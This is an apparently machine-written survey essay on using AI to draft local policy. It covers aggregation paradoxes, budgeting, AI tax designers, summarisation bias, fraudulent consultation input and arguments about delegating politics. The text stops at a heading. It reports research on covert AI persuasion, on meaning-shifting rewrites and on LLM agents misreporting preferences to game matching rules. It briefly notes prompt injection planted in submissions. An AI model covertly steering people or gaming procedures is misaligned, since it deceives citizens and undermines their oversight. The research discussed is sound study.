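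Two majorities can't contradict each other in this way, because at least one person belongs to both and that person's opinions are consistent. Three majorities, however, may have no member in common. In *Paradoxes*, List explains that majorities can contradict each other when three or more propositions can't all be true together, although any smaller selection of them can. For three such propositions, requiring more than two-thirds support for each would prevent this, because all three could pass only if somebody accepted all of them, which nobody with consistent opinions would do. For ten linked details, each would need more than 90% support, which few details of a traffic plan would reach.

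The citizens could instead vote on two of the questions and work out the third from the results. If they vote on spending and taxes, they get a deficit. If they vote on taxes and the deficit, they get no new spending. If they vote on spending and the deficit, they get a tax rise. Each choice overrules the majority on the remaining question and produces the budget that one of the three citizens already wanted, so whoever picks the two questions determines the budget.

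This can happen without anyone planning it. List and Pettit describe a party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. When its members vote in September on cutting other spending, they have to take the earlier votes into account or reopen them.

Collecting people's reasons doesn't avoid the problem either. In another of List and Pettit's examples, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for a guard against electric shocks. They agree the guard is worth it only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and they can bear the loss of pay. Each worker doubts that a different condition is met, so two of the three accept each condition, but all three oppose the plan. A model that drafted policy from the reasons most people accept would recommend the guard.

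It is safer to ask people about complete packages. A drafting model can write several, each with figures that add up, and ordinary software can check the sums. Whichever package is chosen will then be consistent. However, majorities may prefer package A to B, B to C, and C to A, and a package can win even though most people dislike one of its parts.

### Choosing projects within a budget

Participatory budgeting avoids some of these difficulties because every project has a price and the total can't exceed the budget. In *LLMs for Resource Allocation* (2025), a language model chooses which projects to fund. In one example with a budget of 500,000, it ranked the projects by benefit per unit of cost and worked down the list until the next project didn't fit. It chose five projects costing 475,000 in total, the same five that a conventional algorithm picked. Software has long been able to do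 this sorting, so a language model is more useful when residents write their votes in ordinary language, a case the study also tests.

Models can also write the rule that decides which projects get funded. Thach, Sha and Chan (2026), in *Large Language Models for Designing Participatory Budgeting Rules*, tested such rules on more than 600 real cases from the United States, Canada, Poland and the Netherlands. The rules generally produced more total utility than human-designed rules, with similar fairness. A council could publish such a rule and test it on past votes before using it, which is harder to do with a model that makes each decision afresh.

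Both approaches start from a list of projects with known costs, which a slate of residents' wishes doesn't supply.

### Learning a rule from votes

A policy also changes how people behave, often in ways hard to predict from its text. One solution is to let people live under a rule for a while and then vote on it. *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) did this with an online investment game. The system was a neural network that divided up money, not a language model, but it shows what designing a policy to win votes can achieve.

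Four players receive coins in each of ten rounds. One player gets 10, and the other three each get the same number, between 2 and 10. Everyone decides privately how many coins to put into a common fund, which grows by 60% before a rule divides it among the players. If the rule divides it equally, a player gets back only 0.4 coins for each coin contributed, so each player earns the most by contributing nothing and taking a share of what the others put in.

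Suppose the rich player puts in 5 of 10 coins and the poorer players put in both of their 2. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6, and three rules that the researchers took from political philosophy would divide it like this:

| Rule | Rich player gets | Each poorer player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares ("strict egalitarian") | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| In proportion to coins put in ("libertarian") | 8.0 | 3.2 |
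| In proportion to the fraction of one's own coins put in ("liberal egalitarian") | 2.5 | 5.0 |

The third rule rewards people for contributing what they can afford. But the rich player puts in 5 coins and gets 2.5 back. In the most unequal games, rich players tended to stop contributing, which left less for everybody.

Koster and colleagues first trained networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed. These simulated players voted according to their payouts relative to the coins they started with, and the system adjusted its rule to win as many of their votes as possible. New groups of people then played ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a rival, and voted on which to play again. The chance of replaying a rule equalled its share of the group's votes, so nobody gained by voting insincerely.

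The learned rule won 66.2% of votes against equal shares, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian one. It also won 62.4% against human referees, who had trained for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. The learned rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, but it gave almost nothing back to players who put in less than about half of their coins.

A further test showed why the system must predict behaviour correctly. The researchers trained a second system on simulated players who always maximised their own earnings. In unequal games, it paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who form a majority in every group. When real people played, the rich players quickly stopped contributing and the poorer players lost out too. Of all voters, 57.2% preferred the original system's rule.

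These results have limits. The learned rule's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was small, and in the most unequal games it got only 47.4% of the vote, with no reliable difference between the two rules. Players received their starting coins at random rather than earning them, so they may have accepted redistribution more readily than they would in a tax system. They were all paid online participants in the United Kingdom and the United States, and they didn't know which rules came from an AI.

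The system was also trained only to win votes, so in another setting it could learn to sacrifice a minority. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest building protections for minorities into its objective. They present the system as a research method and say that it doesn't support "AI government". *Deep mechanism design*, a 2025 review of such work by Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, adds that people might play differently to influence a real policy if they knew their play would train it. The review describes the field as at the proof-of-concept stage.

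### What a policy does and whether it is worth it

A six-month trial closure would show the council how much shop takings changed and how many people could no longer get to the pharmacy. A good model might predict both figures without a trial. Neither the trial nor the model could establish how much extra trade would justify cutting one resident off from the pharmacy.

A later experiment shows that people can turn down the rule with the best predicted results. In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a manager hands out resources from a shared pool to four players, who each decide how much to give back. Whatever they give back grows by 40%. A system trained to maximise the players' total earnings produced about 150% more than the best of three simple rules. The system cut off players who gave nothing back, but usually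 let them back in within five rounds.

The researchers then wrote a simple rule that copied the AI system's main features. While the pool is low, the rule favours people who gave back most, and once the pool is nearly full, it shares almost equally. An improved version of the AI system still earned players more than this rule, but with less equality. Even so, players judged the simple rule fairer and easier to understand, and said they would rather play under it again. They may have preferred it partly because the instructions explained the simple rule clearly but gave only the AI system's goal.

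In tax policy, facts and values can even have separate places in one formula. The economist Emmanuel Saez derived this one for the tax rate on an extra dollar of income:

rate = (1 − *G*) / (1 − *G* + *ae*)

Here *a* describes how quickly incomes thin out towards the top, and *e* is how much people's earnings change when they keep more or less of each extra dollar. Both are facts about the economy, though *e* is hard to measure. *G* is how much society values another dollar for people above that income, compared with a dollar for the average person.

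If *a* is 1.5, *e* is 0.25 and *G* is 0, the rate is 73%. If people respond twice as strongly, so that *e* is 0.5, the rate falls to 57%. It also falls to 57% if *e* stays at 0.25 but society values a rich person's dollar at half the average instead of at nothing, so that *G* is 0.5. Two politicians who propose 57% may therefore disagree about how people behave, about what the rich deserve, or about both. Better data could settle only the disagreement about behaviour.

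AI-designed taxes contain the same two ingredients, but the value judgement is easier to overlook because it is in the system's objective. Tacchetti and colleagues describe an early example called the AI Economist, which set taxes for simulated players who gathered materials and built houses. Its objective was productivity multiplied by equality, so a rise in output of just over 11% would offset a 10% fall in equality. It set rates above 50% for all incomes and up to 80% for lower ones, which hardly any government would consider. The review cites these rates as an example of how simulated people can differ from real ones, but a different objective could also have changed the rates.

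In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models play both the tax planner and 100 workers, whose earning power and backgrounds came from US census data. The planner's tax schedule raised "social welfare" by 93% compared with the actual federal rates. A conventional search, which started from the planner's solution and tried variations, raised it by 114%. The study calculates social welfare by dividing each worker's utility by that worker's income and adding up the results, so a unit of utility counts ten times as much for someone on $20,000 as for someone on $200,000. The percentages therefore don't measure gains in income or happiness. Utility also drops when a simulated worker is dissatisfied with the tax system, so part of the gain may come from satisfying characters played by a language model.

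*TaxAgent* (2025) reports the opposite ranking. Its language-model planner achieved the best social outcome of four tax systems, ahead of Saez's approach. The two studies used different simulated economies and measures of success, so they can't show which method would work better for a real treasury.

Karten and colleagues also let the simulated workers elect the planner, but an election may not remove the need for researchers to make a value judgement. In one run with three workers, two kept putting each other in charge, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility than the other two.

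## How a draft can be tilted by the model or by participants

A traffic plan can fail to reflect what residents wanted even if its figures add up and it assigns every task to a named body. The drafting model may have left out some residents' views or changed their meaning. Some residents may have exaggerated or submitted the same complaint many times. If the system also explains its plan, the explanation may have persuaded people to accept it.

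### Views that go missing

A resident can check a draft against her own comment but not against a thousand others, so omissions of other people's views are hard to notice. DeliberationBank, a dataset for testing how well models summarise public opinion, contains 3,000 people's opinions on ten questions, including tipping, tariffs and health insurance. It also contains ratings from 4,500 people, who scored AI-written summaries on four qualities, including how well a summary reflected their own view. The researchers trained a small model, DeliberationJudge, on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a summary, then used it to score summaries by 18 language models.

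The researchers collected another 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, one about US tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives, and asked participants whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. Only those who answered yes, rather than no or not sure, counted as the minority. Every model's summaries represented the minority less well than everyone else. On a scale from 0 to 1, the gap was as large as 0.08 for tariffs and about 0.02 for AI. The researchers also analyzed all ten questions using a second definition, which counted an opinion as a minority view if its wording was unusually different from the rest. The average gap was then 0.036, compared with 0.001 for people picked at random.

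These gaps are small but consistent, with each model's average between 0.031 and 0.040. It is less clear that they are unfair, because a short summary of many opinions has to leave something out, and a proportional one would give rare views less space. People can also be wrong about what most Americans think.

The scores are uncertain because they come from DeliberationJudge, whose predictions correlated only about 0.5 with people's ratings of how well a summary represented them. General-purpose language models predicted these ratings less well, with correlations of no more than about 0.4, which means they accounted for at most about 16% of the variation. Low and colleagues' comparison of ten drafting methods and the ratings of PROSE's Bowling Green slate both relied on general-purpose models. Averaging many ratings reduces a model's random errors, but it doesn't remove a consistent bias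 toward a certain style or opinion.

The order of the comments made no consistent difference in DeliberationBank, at least for the two models tested with lists of 500 and 1,000 comments. But speaking order mattered a great deal in summaries of parliamentary debates. In *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025) had five models summarise 50 European Parliament debates containing 1,242 speeches. Another model then tried to reconstruct each speech from the summary alone, and the researchers measured how closely the result matched the original. Two Claude models covered early speakers best. Gemma 3 and Phi-4, which are much smaller, covered the last speakers best and left out many in the middle. Order affected GPT-5's summaries least. Order may have mattered more in this study because speeches are longer than comments and the test required the summary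 to make clear who had said what.

Breaking up the work reduced the order effect, but telling the models to give all speakers equal attention didn't. In the more successful version, the model first summarised each speech under fixed headings, such as position, argument and proposal. It then combined the speeches heading by heading before writing the final summary. A council could do the same with residents' comments.

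The summaries still represented speakers of less widely used languages less well, even when the models worked from official English translations. The Claude models and Phi-4 also covered left-of-centre parties more fully than others, mostly by omitting less of what those parties' speakers said. Cunningham and colleagues could detect this in Phi-4 only after reducing the order effect, because its ordinary summaries had left out so many speakers from every party.

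### Drafts that lean

A model can also slightly change the meaning of a comment it includes. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written arguments and posts on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to write social media posts based on these texts while preserving the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

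All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The main analysis excluded rewritten posts that reversed the writer's stance, so writers might well accept these shifts. A drafting model that condenses residents' comments does similar work and could shift those comments in the same way, though the study didn't test group statements.

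Tsirtsis and colleagues then asked what happens when people keep reading one another's rewritten posts. In their mathematical model, each person *i* has an initial opinion *x*ᵢ(0) and repeatedly updates it:

*x*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *λx*ᵢ(0) + (1 − *λ*) Σⱼ *W*ᵢⱼ *f*(*x*ⱼ(*t*))

The number *λ* measures stubbornness, and *W*ᵢⱼ is the influence of person *j* on person *i*. The function *f* is the AI's rewriting. In the simplest version, *f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, which pulls every opinion towards a fixed point *ν*, more strongly when *m* is small. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced across the network, the long-run shift in average opinion equals the shift from a single round of rewriting multiplied by

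(1 − *λ*) / (*λ* + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*))

Suppose a town's average opinion of a car ban is 0.4, slightly against. The AI pulls towards 0.8, with *m* = 0.9 and *λ* = 0.2. One round of rewriting raises the average by 0.04, which hardly anyone would notice. The multiplier is about 2.9, so the average eventually settles at 0.51, slightly in favour.

In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, 60% of them using the AI, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The simulations didn't measure changes in real people's opinions, and they assume that people take rewritten posts at face value and that users of the AI never post without it. A drafting procedure could have this feedback only if it runs for several rounds, with participants reading the model's draft, adjusting their opinions and sending them back to the same model.

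Research on models' political leanings gives only a rough idea of which way a draft will tilt. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used role-play to score eight models from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, Grok, averaged slightly on the conservative side of zero, but the difference could have been chance. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) found that larger models tend to give left-wing, libertarian answers on a standard political questionnaire, but cautions that this doesn't prove each model has a stable ideology.

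A model's left leaning can disappear when it votes on concrete proposals. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, compared models' answers to a Swiss voting-advice questionnaire with their votes on Swiss referendums. The models agreed most with left parties on the questionnaire but with centrist parties on the referendums. Two models voted no on 83% to 94% of the referendums, at similar rates for progressive and conservative proposals. Some models also changed their answers depending on the language of the question. Mistral was consistent across languages only 50% of the time, compared with 98% for GPT-5.4.

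Referendums are closer to policy drafting than questionnaires are. A model that resists change would tilt the 55/45 town's plan towards leaving the streets as they are, and an audit that looked only for left-right bias could miss this. A model's stated opinions also don't reliably predict how it will edit. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' tests, opinions and edits had a correlation of only 0.41, and on atheism they pointed in opposite directions.

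### Exaggerated, duplicated and planted input

Even an unbiased model can produce a distorted draft from misleading input. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem implies that residents can sometimes gain by misreporting their preferences under the rules that choose among drafts, but it doesn't show how many will exaggerate. Research on drafting systems has often left out this problem. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025) simulates an AI mediator that proposes compromises, but leaves the study of participants who misreport their preferences to future work.

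AI representatives might exaggerate more skilfully than their users. The most direct evidence comes from *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), which studied procedures that pair participants with partners based on their stated preferences. When AI agents knew everyone's preferences, some misreported their own. Under a simple procedure called the Boston mechanism, the agents that misreported got partners they preferred, sometimes at other agents' expense. Under a more complicated procedure, misreporting often left them worse off. The results don't show whether those agents misunderstood the rules or overthought their strategy.

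There is still no evidence on whether language models vote strategically. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 600 small elections. In half of them, one voter can get a better result by misstating their preferences, and software finds every ballot that would achieve this. A random ballot succeeds in 22% of those elections, so a model must beat that figure to show any skill. The researchers have published the test and baselines like this one, but no results for language models.

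Adding fake participants takes no such skill. If somebody adds 25 invented residents to the 55/45 town, all wanting no change, supporters of no change outnumber supporters of the ban by 70 to 55 and win under majority rule. Proportional rules are also vulnerable. On a slate of five statements for 125 people, a group of 25 is entitled to one, so the invented residents could claim a statement.

An ordinary consultation has drawn fraudulent responses on a large scale. *How reliable is public consultation in the age of AI?* (Black, 2026) relays press coverage of a University of Edinburgh study of a British consultation on vaping that opened in October 2023. The health department identified 76% of the 118,756 responses as fraudulent, and almost all of these opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Among the valid responses, 79.6% supported the plans. If every fraudulent response had counted as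 opposition, support would have appeared to be about 19%. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (SEJ, 2026) describes officials in several U.S. communities receiving large numbers of seemingly fake comments against renewable energy.

Comment totals can be inflated without anyone writing fake comments. Until September 2026, the US government's comment portal let anyone who attached a file enter how many people the comment represented, and it added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026) note in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* that reporters cited 500,000 comments on a proposed rule about federal grants that had received about 164,000. American agencies can ignore such totals when they decide. Marcum and Paine (2026) point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* that the law doesn't require agencies to consider the volume of comments, and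 that agencies focus on the substance of distinct arguments. A drafting system that counts votes or measures the size of groups can't ignore numbers, so its operators have to ensure that each submission comes from a different eligible person. They can check identities or draw participants by lottery, but identity checks may put off people who would only speak anonymously.

Many AI-written submissions come from real people, however, and a filter that removed them would silence those people. Kommersant's *The Guardian* (2026), a summary of the British newspaper's reporting, quotes a Labour Party correspondence officer who says AI had some part in half of the emails the party receives. Chatbots may help people who find formal writing difficult, but they can also leave out what those people know best. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with human ones. Procedural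 points made up 60% of the AI's claims and 16% of the human claims, while claims from personal experience made up 0.8% of the AI's. A chatbot might, for example, leave out a resident's account of walking from the bus stop to the pharmacy. A short interview that asks for such details would probably preserve more of them than an empty text box.

Participants can also plant text in their submissions to influence the model directly. Gudiño-Rosero found that such text can distort an AI-drafted consensus and that defences reduce the effect.

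### When the system argues for its draft

A chatbot can answer each resident's questions about a draft, such as why it bans deliveries after nine, but it can also change their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which participants discussed British policy questions by text with either an AI or a human persuader. Elite competitive debaters moved participants' agreement by about 8 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved it by about 13. Of the people who started out opposed, 48% ended up in favour after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

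The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can supply quickly. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it was as persuasive as debaters who had received extra coaching. Short answers would therefore make a drafting system less persuasive, but those coached debaters still moved opinion by almost 10 points.

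Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, found a much smaller effect in ordinary chatbot use. They gave 3,160 American voters a general-purpose assistant. For some of them, it quietly argued against their opinion of a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a monthly payment of $1,500 by an estimated 1 percentage point, which could have been chance, compared with 21 points after a single openly persuasive conversation.

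The covert version had few chances to work, because 40% of the participants assigned to it never had a conversation that mentioned the subject. People use a drafting system to discuss the policy, so a smaller test in the same study is more relevant. Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with the assistant, which had hidden instructions either to be balanced or to present social media more favourably. The favourable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about half the effect of the open conversation, and 0.10 remained three weeks later.

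In both studies, the researchers instructed the AI to persuade. A drafting system might have no such instruction, but if its developers reward it for final approval, it could learn to raise approval by persuading people as well as by improving the draft. In the 55/45 town, changing six minds would overturn the majority. The safest arrangement is to record people's judgments of the draft before anyone discusses it with them. If residents then want explanations, the council could offer arguments for every option, not only the winning one, and report the votes from before and after.

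### What the usual remedies can catch

Publishing the instructions given to a model lets outsiders trace a slant to its cause. The social network X publishes the prompt for "Explain this post", a feature that uses Grok to add context to users' posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran it five times on each of 78 posts about abortion. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it, while for pro-life posts, most supported it and 4% opposed it. The researchers removed the prompt's four guidelines one at a time and found that the imbalance depended on the one that told Grok to challenge mainstream narratives, without which it was no longer statistically significant.

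The guideline applied to posts on every subject, so reading the prompt would not have been enough. The researchers also had to run the model with and without the guideline. A council that publishes its prompt should therefore give outsiders access to the same model and, with residents' consent, a set of comments to test it on.

Running the model several times helps reveal views that a single draft left out by chance. If a view has an even chance of appearing in each of five independent drafts, it will be missing from all five only about 3% of the time. Shuffling the comments before each run would also keep the same residents' comments from always being in the middle. But more runs won't recover a view that the model consistently leaves out.

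Using several models helps when their faults differ. For example, combining a model that favours early speakers with one that favours late speakers could give a more even summary. The benefit is smaller for political slant, because Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different companies had largely similar biases, perhaps because their training data overlaps. Agreement between models may therefore reflect a shared bias.

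A minority report sets out the objections that a draft doesn't meet, so the council can see the disagreement. But if the same model writes both the report and the draft, it may omit the same people from both. Quoting participants avoids the rewriting problem. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) compares ways of choosing a small set of participants' own statements. The chosen statements can still repeat one another, as with the abortion slate.

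The most direct remedy is to show people the draft and ask whether it represents them. In the Habermas Machine experiments, participants responded to drafts with written critiques. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that the revised statements gave minorities more than their proportional weight, so this remedy can overcorrect.

A large consultation can't easily ask everyone about a draft, and a random sample may miss small groups. With 50 randomly chosen residents, the chance of including at least one member of a group is over 99% if the group makes up 10% of the town, but only about 64% if it makes up 2%. The organisers could add people whose comments were unusual, and ask each of them whether they approve of the draft and what it left out. An AI judge would be cheaper, but such judges' ratings track people's own only weakly, so it is better suited to finding drafts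 that need checking than to approving them.

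## Which political tasks can be delegated and which cannot

Better models and checks can reduce omissions, slanted wording and fake submissions. Some philosophers and lawyers argue that people should keep certain political tasks even if a model could do them without mistakes. Others think most limits on delegation reflect the weaknesses of today's technology and should disappear as it improves. Whether to delegate can depend on the task, since a good reason for people to keep the final vote may not rule out letting a model write the draft.

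### The case for delegating more

Hidalgo's augmented democracy rests on the idea that countries have politicians mainly because millions of citizens can't meet and vote on every law. Lechterman, in *The Perfect Politician*, describes the fullest version, in which each citizen trains a bot and the bots negotiate with one another until they agree on legislation. Laws would then draw on everybody's wishes, not only those of people whose candidate won. *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy* also allows for a more modest role, in which digital twins assist voters and help them participate more. It traces this idea to the psychologist and computer scientist Joseph Licklider, who suggested in the 1960s that people and computers could make better decisions together than either could alone.

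In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that voters could amend a ballot measure and vote again, as legislators do with bills, if each voter had an AI proxy to represent their views. Voters can now only accept or reject a fixed text, so a popular idea can fail because of one clumsy clause, and its supporters may wait years for another chance. The proxy would vote on its own when the voter's record made the answer clear and ask the voter otherwise. To decide how far to trust it, the voter could have it predict their answers to new questions and then correct it. Some voters would want to be consulted much more often than others.

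Schneier and Sanders think proxies could also make politics more equal. People on low incomes vote less often, and minorities spread thinly across many districts may never elect anyone. Proxies would give both groups a say on every question, if everyone had equal access to one. Proxies could also represent children or future generations in a debate without giving them a vote.

Whether proxies would make the count fairer depends on how their errors are distributed. A proxy that is right 90% of the time would cast 20 wrong votes on a ballot with 200 questions. Such errors might not change the result. If proxies misread a tenth of each camp in the 55/45 town, support for the car ban falls only from 55 to 54. But if they misread only supporters of the ban, six errors are enough to overturn the majority. The Brazilian experiment suggests that uneven errors are a risk, since its models predicted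 liberals and graduates more accurately than other people.

Schneier and Sanders themselves worry that a proxy might favour the company that built it, or that someone might hack it. They worry most that people would lose the habit of forming opinions, which requires education, discussion and argument. A voter who hears about the debate only from a proxy might start to accept the proxy's account of what the voter believes. They concede that societies may end up using AI only to help people deliberate and build consensus.

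Lechterman doubts that politicians merely process preferences. They also bargain with colleagues, find experts and manage staff, and voters can remove them. The chatbot Alisa, which challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2018, could do none of this. Objections about ability weaken as models improve, and current AI agents can do far more than Alisa could. Better models are less likely to resolve Lechterman's concern about inequality. Direct democracy may favour people with the education, time and motivation to use it well, and some citizens would train their bots far more carefully than others.

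### If a model governed better than people

Lechterman separates objections about ability from objections of principle by imagining an "algocrat", a system that has read everything ever digitised, knows what citizens want, and decides by its own judgment of justice and the common good. Many philosophers value democracy because it produces more peace, prosperity and respect for rights than other systems. If the algocrat produced better results still, these philosophers would have to hand power to it. Others value democracy because equal votes express equal standing, whereas a king ranks above his subjects. But the algocrat isn't a member of society, so its rule would not obviously place one person above another. This second defence may be stronger in practice, because somebody would have to build and maintain the algocrat, and that person or company would hold power that others lacked.

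A third defence relies on self-government. Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, imagines a system called Landru that gathers data on the whole population and proposes policies that nearly everyone considers better than the politicians' own. The politicians begin to adopt its proposals unchanged. Eventually the citizens vote in a referendum to abolish the politicians and let Landru make policy by itself.

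The example is aimed at a proposal by the philosopher Alexander Guerrero, who would replace elected parliaments with randomly chosen legislatures of about 300 people, each covering a single subject. Guerrero argues that they would respond better to the public and govern better. Slater points out that Landru could do better still on both counts, and cheaply. Anyone who thinks something would be missing under Landru must therefore value something besides responsiveness and good results. Slater's candidate is authorisation, and the argument runs as follows:

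1. A community governs itself only if it is responsible for the important decisions that shape its life.
2. It is responsible for a decision only if it authorised that decision. A decision that merely matches what the community would have chosen doesn't qualify.
3. It can authorise only what it understands, at least in outline.
4. Landru's policies take effect without the community authorising them, so a community under Landru doesn't govern itself, however good the policies are.

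Slater supports the second step by comparing Landru to an office assistant. An assistant who orders new furniture without permission wrongs the employer, even if the employer would have ordered the same furniture a week later. If the employer had told the assistant to decide such things alone, the employer wouldn't have been wronged, but still wouldn't have made the decision.

The best reply is that a community can authorise the delegation itself, as Landru's citizens did in their referendum. Slater answers that self-government has to continue over time, so one vote isn't enough, and that a vote every fifty years on whether to keep Landru would hardly be better. But Slater doesn't say how often people must vote or in how much detail, and how much delegation the argument rules out depends on both. Slater counts voting for representatives as authorisation, although few voters could describe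 most of the laws their representatives pass. If electing a council authorises its traffic plan, electing a council that promised to adopt a model's traffic plans might authorise those too.

Another difficulty is that communities don't choose as one person does. The forty-five residents who voted against the ban may feel no more responsible for it than for one of Landru's decrees. Slater assumes that groups can govern themselves roughly as individuals do, but acknowledges that philosophers dispute this. Lechterman adds that many people might give up some self-government if doing so greatly reduced injustice.

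The argument nevertheless gives a good reason for regular, informed ratification, and almost no reason to keep models from drafting. Slater accepts AI-written policy if the public receives an explanation and then votes. Ireland did something similar without AI when a citizens' assembly set the question for its referendum on abortion. The explanation only has to be clear enough that some people can follow it and explain it to the rest. A draft that nobody can explain would not meet these conditions, even if voters approved it.

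### What citizens would lose by not taking part

Lazar and Manuali (2024) would go further and keep language models out of formal democratic decisions altogether. They argue partly that some parts of democracy matter because citizens do them, not only because of what they produce. Having a machine do them instead destroys that value, even if its output is identical. For example, if a model votes exactly as a resident would have, the resident has still taken no part in governing the town.

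Lazar and Manuali also argue that when citizens disagree deeply and some have much more power than others, the losing side needs a fair procedure it can inspect. Losing residents can check a show of hands by counting, but they have to trust a calculation based on predicted preferences, because nobody can fully follow it. Lazar and Manuali still see good uses for models in the informal public sphere, where people look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account.

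Cosmos Institute's *Politics Cannot be Simulated* distinguishes two purposes of civic life, combining citizens' preferences and forming the citizens themselves. In ancient Athens, about 30,000 men could vote in an assembly that met some forty times a year, and most of them spent a year on the council that set its agenda. Professional administrators would have been quicker. Alexis de Tocqueville, who studied American democracy in the 1830s, thought juries were slower than judges and more likely to get the law wrong, but valued them because they taught people to take responsibility. On this view, people learn to govern by living with the consequences of decisions they made together, which no AI system can do for them. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* makes the related criticism that AI engineers concentrate on combining beliefs people have already formed.

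One objection is that few people get practice in governing now. Citizens' panels include only a tiny share of the public, and everyone else mostly just votes every few years, which takes minutes. When a council uses a model to draft proposals, the model usually replaces an official's work, so residents lose no practice. Athens also excluded almost nine tenths of the people who lived under its laws. The Cosmos Institute accepts that modern democracies long ago began to put combining preferences ahead of forming citizens, and that AI may improve decisions. It also welcomes tools that make it easier to take part, such as those that translate planning documents into plain language. Its evidence that participation improves citizens is historical and doesn't measure the effect.

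The point about losers also has a reply. Even if nobody can trace how a model wrote its drafts, the town can still choose among them with paper ballots and a published rule. The loser can then check the count, though not how the shortlist was produced. Both objections therefore count most against AI representatives that vote or speak in a person's place, as Habermolt's do, and much less against the Habermas Machine, which leaves the final votes to people.

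### The non-delegable core

Engin and Hand introduced the idea of a non-delegable core in *The Non-Delegable Core* (2025). It consists of the functions of government that must stay under human authority because democratic legitimacy requires it, whether or not AI has the ability to perform them. Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, give four criteria. A decision belongs to the core if it involves fundamental rights, coercive power, irreversible consequences, or moral judgment that nobody can fully specify in advance. They reason as follows:

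1. Decisions of this kind are legitimate only if an identifiable person is accountable for them, which means that others can punish or remove that person.
2. The authority behind the decision must lead back, link by link, to the people it governs. Authorisation is a relationship between people, so the chain can't end in a machine.
3. Somebody must also answer for consequences that nobody foresaw.
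4. A model can't bear responsibility, so it can't meet any of these conditions. A human being must therefore be present in the act of deciding.

Being present in a decision demands more than reviewing it. An official who receives a model's list of benefit cuts and signs it hasn't taken part in the decision in the required sense. Engin and colleagues expect review to weaken as models improve, because reviewers will have less and less reason to overrule them and will eventually defer. They call this problem the accountability-capability paradox.

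Engin and colleagues illustrate this with Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients. Officials gradually removed human review, and hundreds of thousands of the debts turned out to be unlawful. It took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable. The case is good evidence that governments need a named person in charge from the start. It is weaker evidence for the paradox, because the system made so many errors that reviewers would have had plenty to correct. However, Engin and colleagues say that a system that only seems competent can produce the same deference.

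They also answer three objections. The first is that people write the rules a system follows, so its decisions are already human. They reply that core decisions are the ones the rules didn't foresee. The second is that another AI system could supervise the first. They reply that this lengthens the chain of supervision without reaching a person. The third, which they consider the strongest, is that algorithms can be more consistent than human bureaucracies and easier to inspect and challenge. They agree that this improves decisions, but say it doesn't provide anyone to answer for them.

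This last reply shows that somebody must answer for a decision, but it doesn't clearly show that the same person must be present when the decision is made. Engin and colleagues themselves describe the traditional minister as responsible for every decision made under the minister's authority, and no minister can be present for them all. If a minister can answer for a clerk's decision, a minister could perhaps answer for a model's. Engin and colleagues might reply that the clerk is also a person who made the decision and whom the department can discipline, but they would then have to explain why it isn't enough for the minister alone to be answerable.

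The boundaries of the core are also uncertain, because nearly every law is coercive to some degree. The whole traffic plan belongs to the core if a fine for driving down the station road on a Saturday counts as coercive power. If only something as severe as detention counts, most of the plan falls outside it, except perhaps the closure's effect on a disabled resident who can't otherwise reach the pharmacy. Engin and colleagues leave the boundary in each field to later work. The exact boundary may make little difference for an ordinary AI-drafted proposal, because councillors who debate a plan and vote on it are taking part in the decision. The danger is that they will adopt drafts without weighing them, and how often reviewers do this is an empirical question.

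Engin and colleagues argue that some harms appear only across many decisions, none of which belongs to the core alone. If 300 councils used a model that always left out the same kind of objection, no single council would notice, so some institution would have to monitor all the drafts and have the power to correct the pattern. They also argue that the chain of authority must reach the right people. In Scotland and Wales, devolved governments run the health services, but the UK Parliament controls the rules on data protection and medical devices that govern AI used in them. A national model with a built-in policy on car bans would similarly bypass the council that residents elected to decide about their streets.

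### Who chooses the rule

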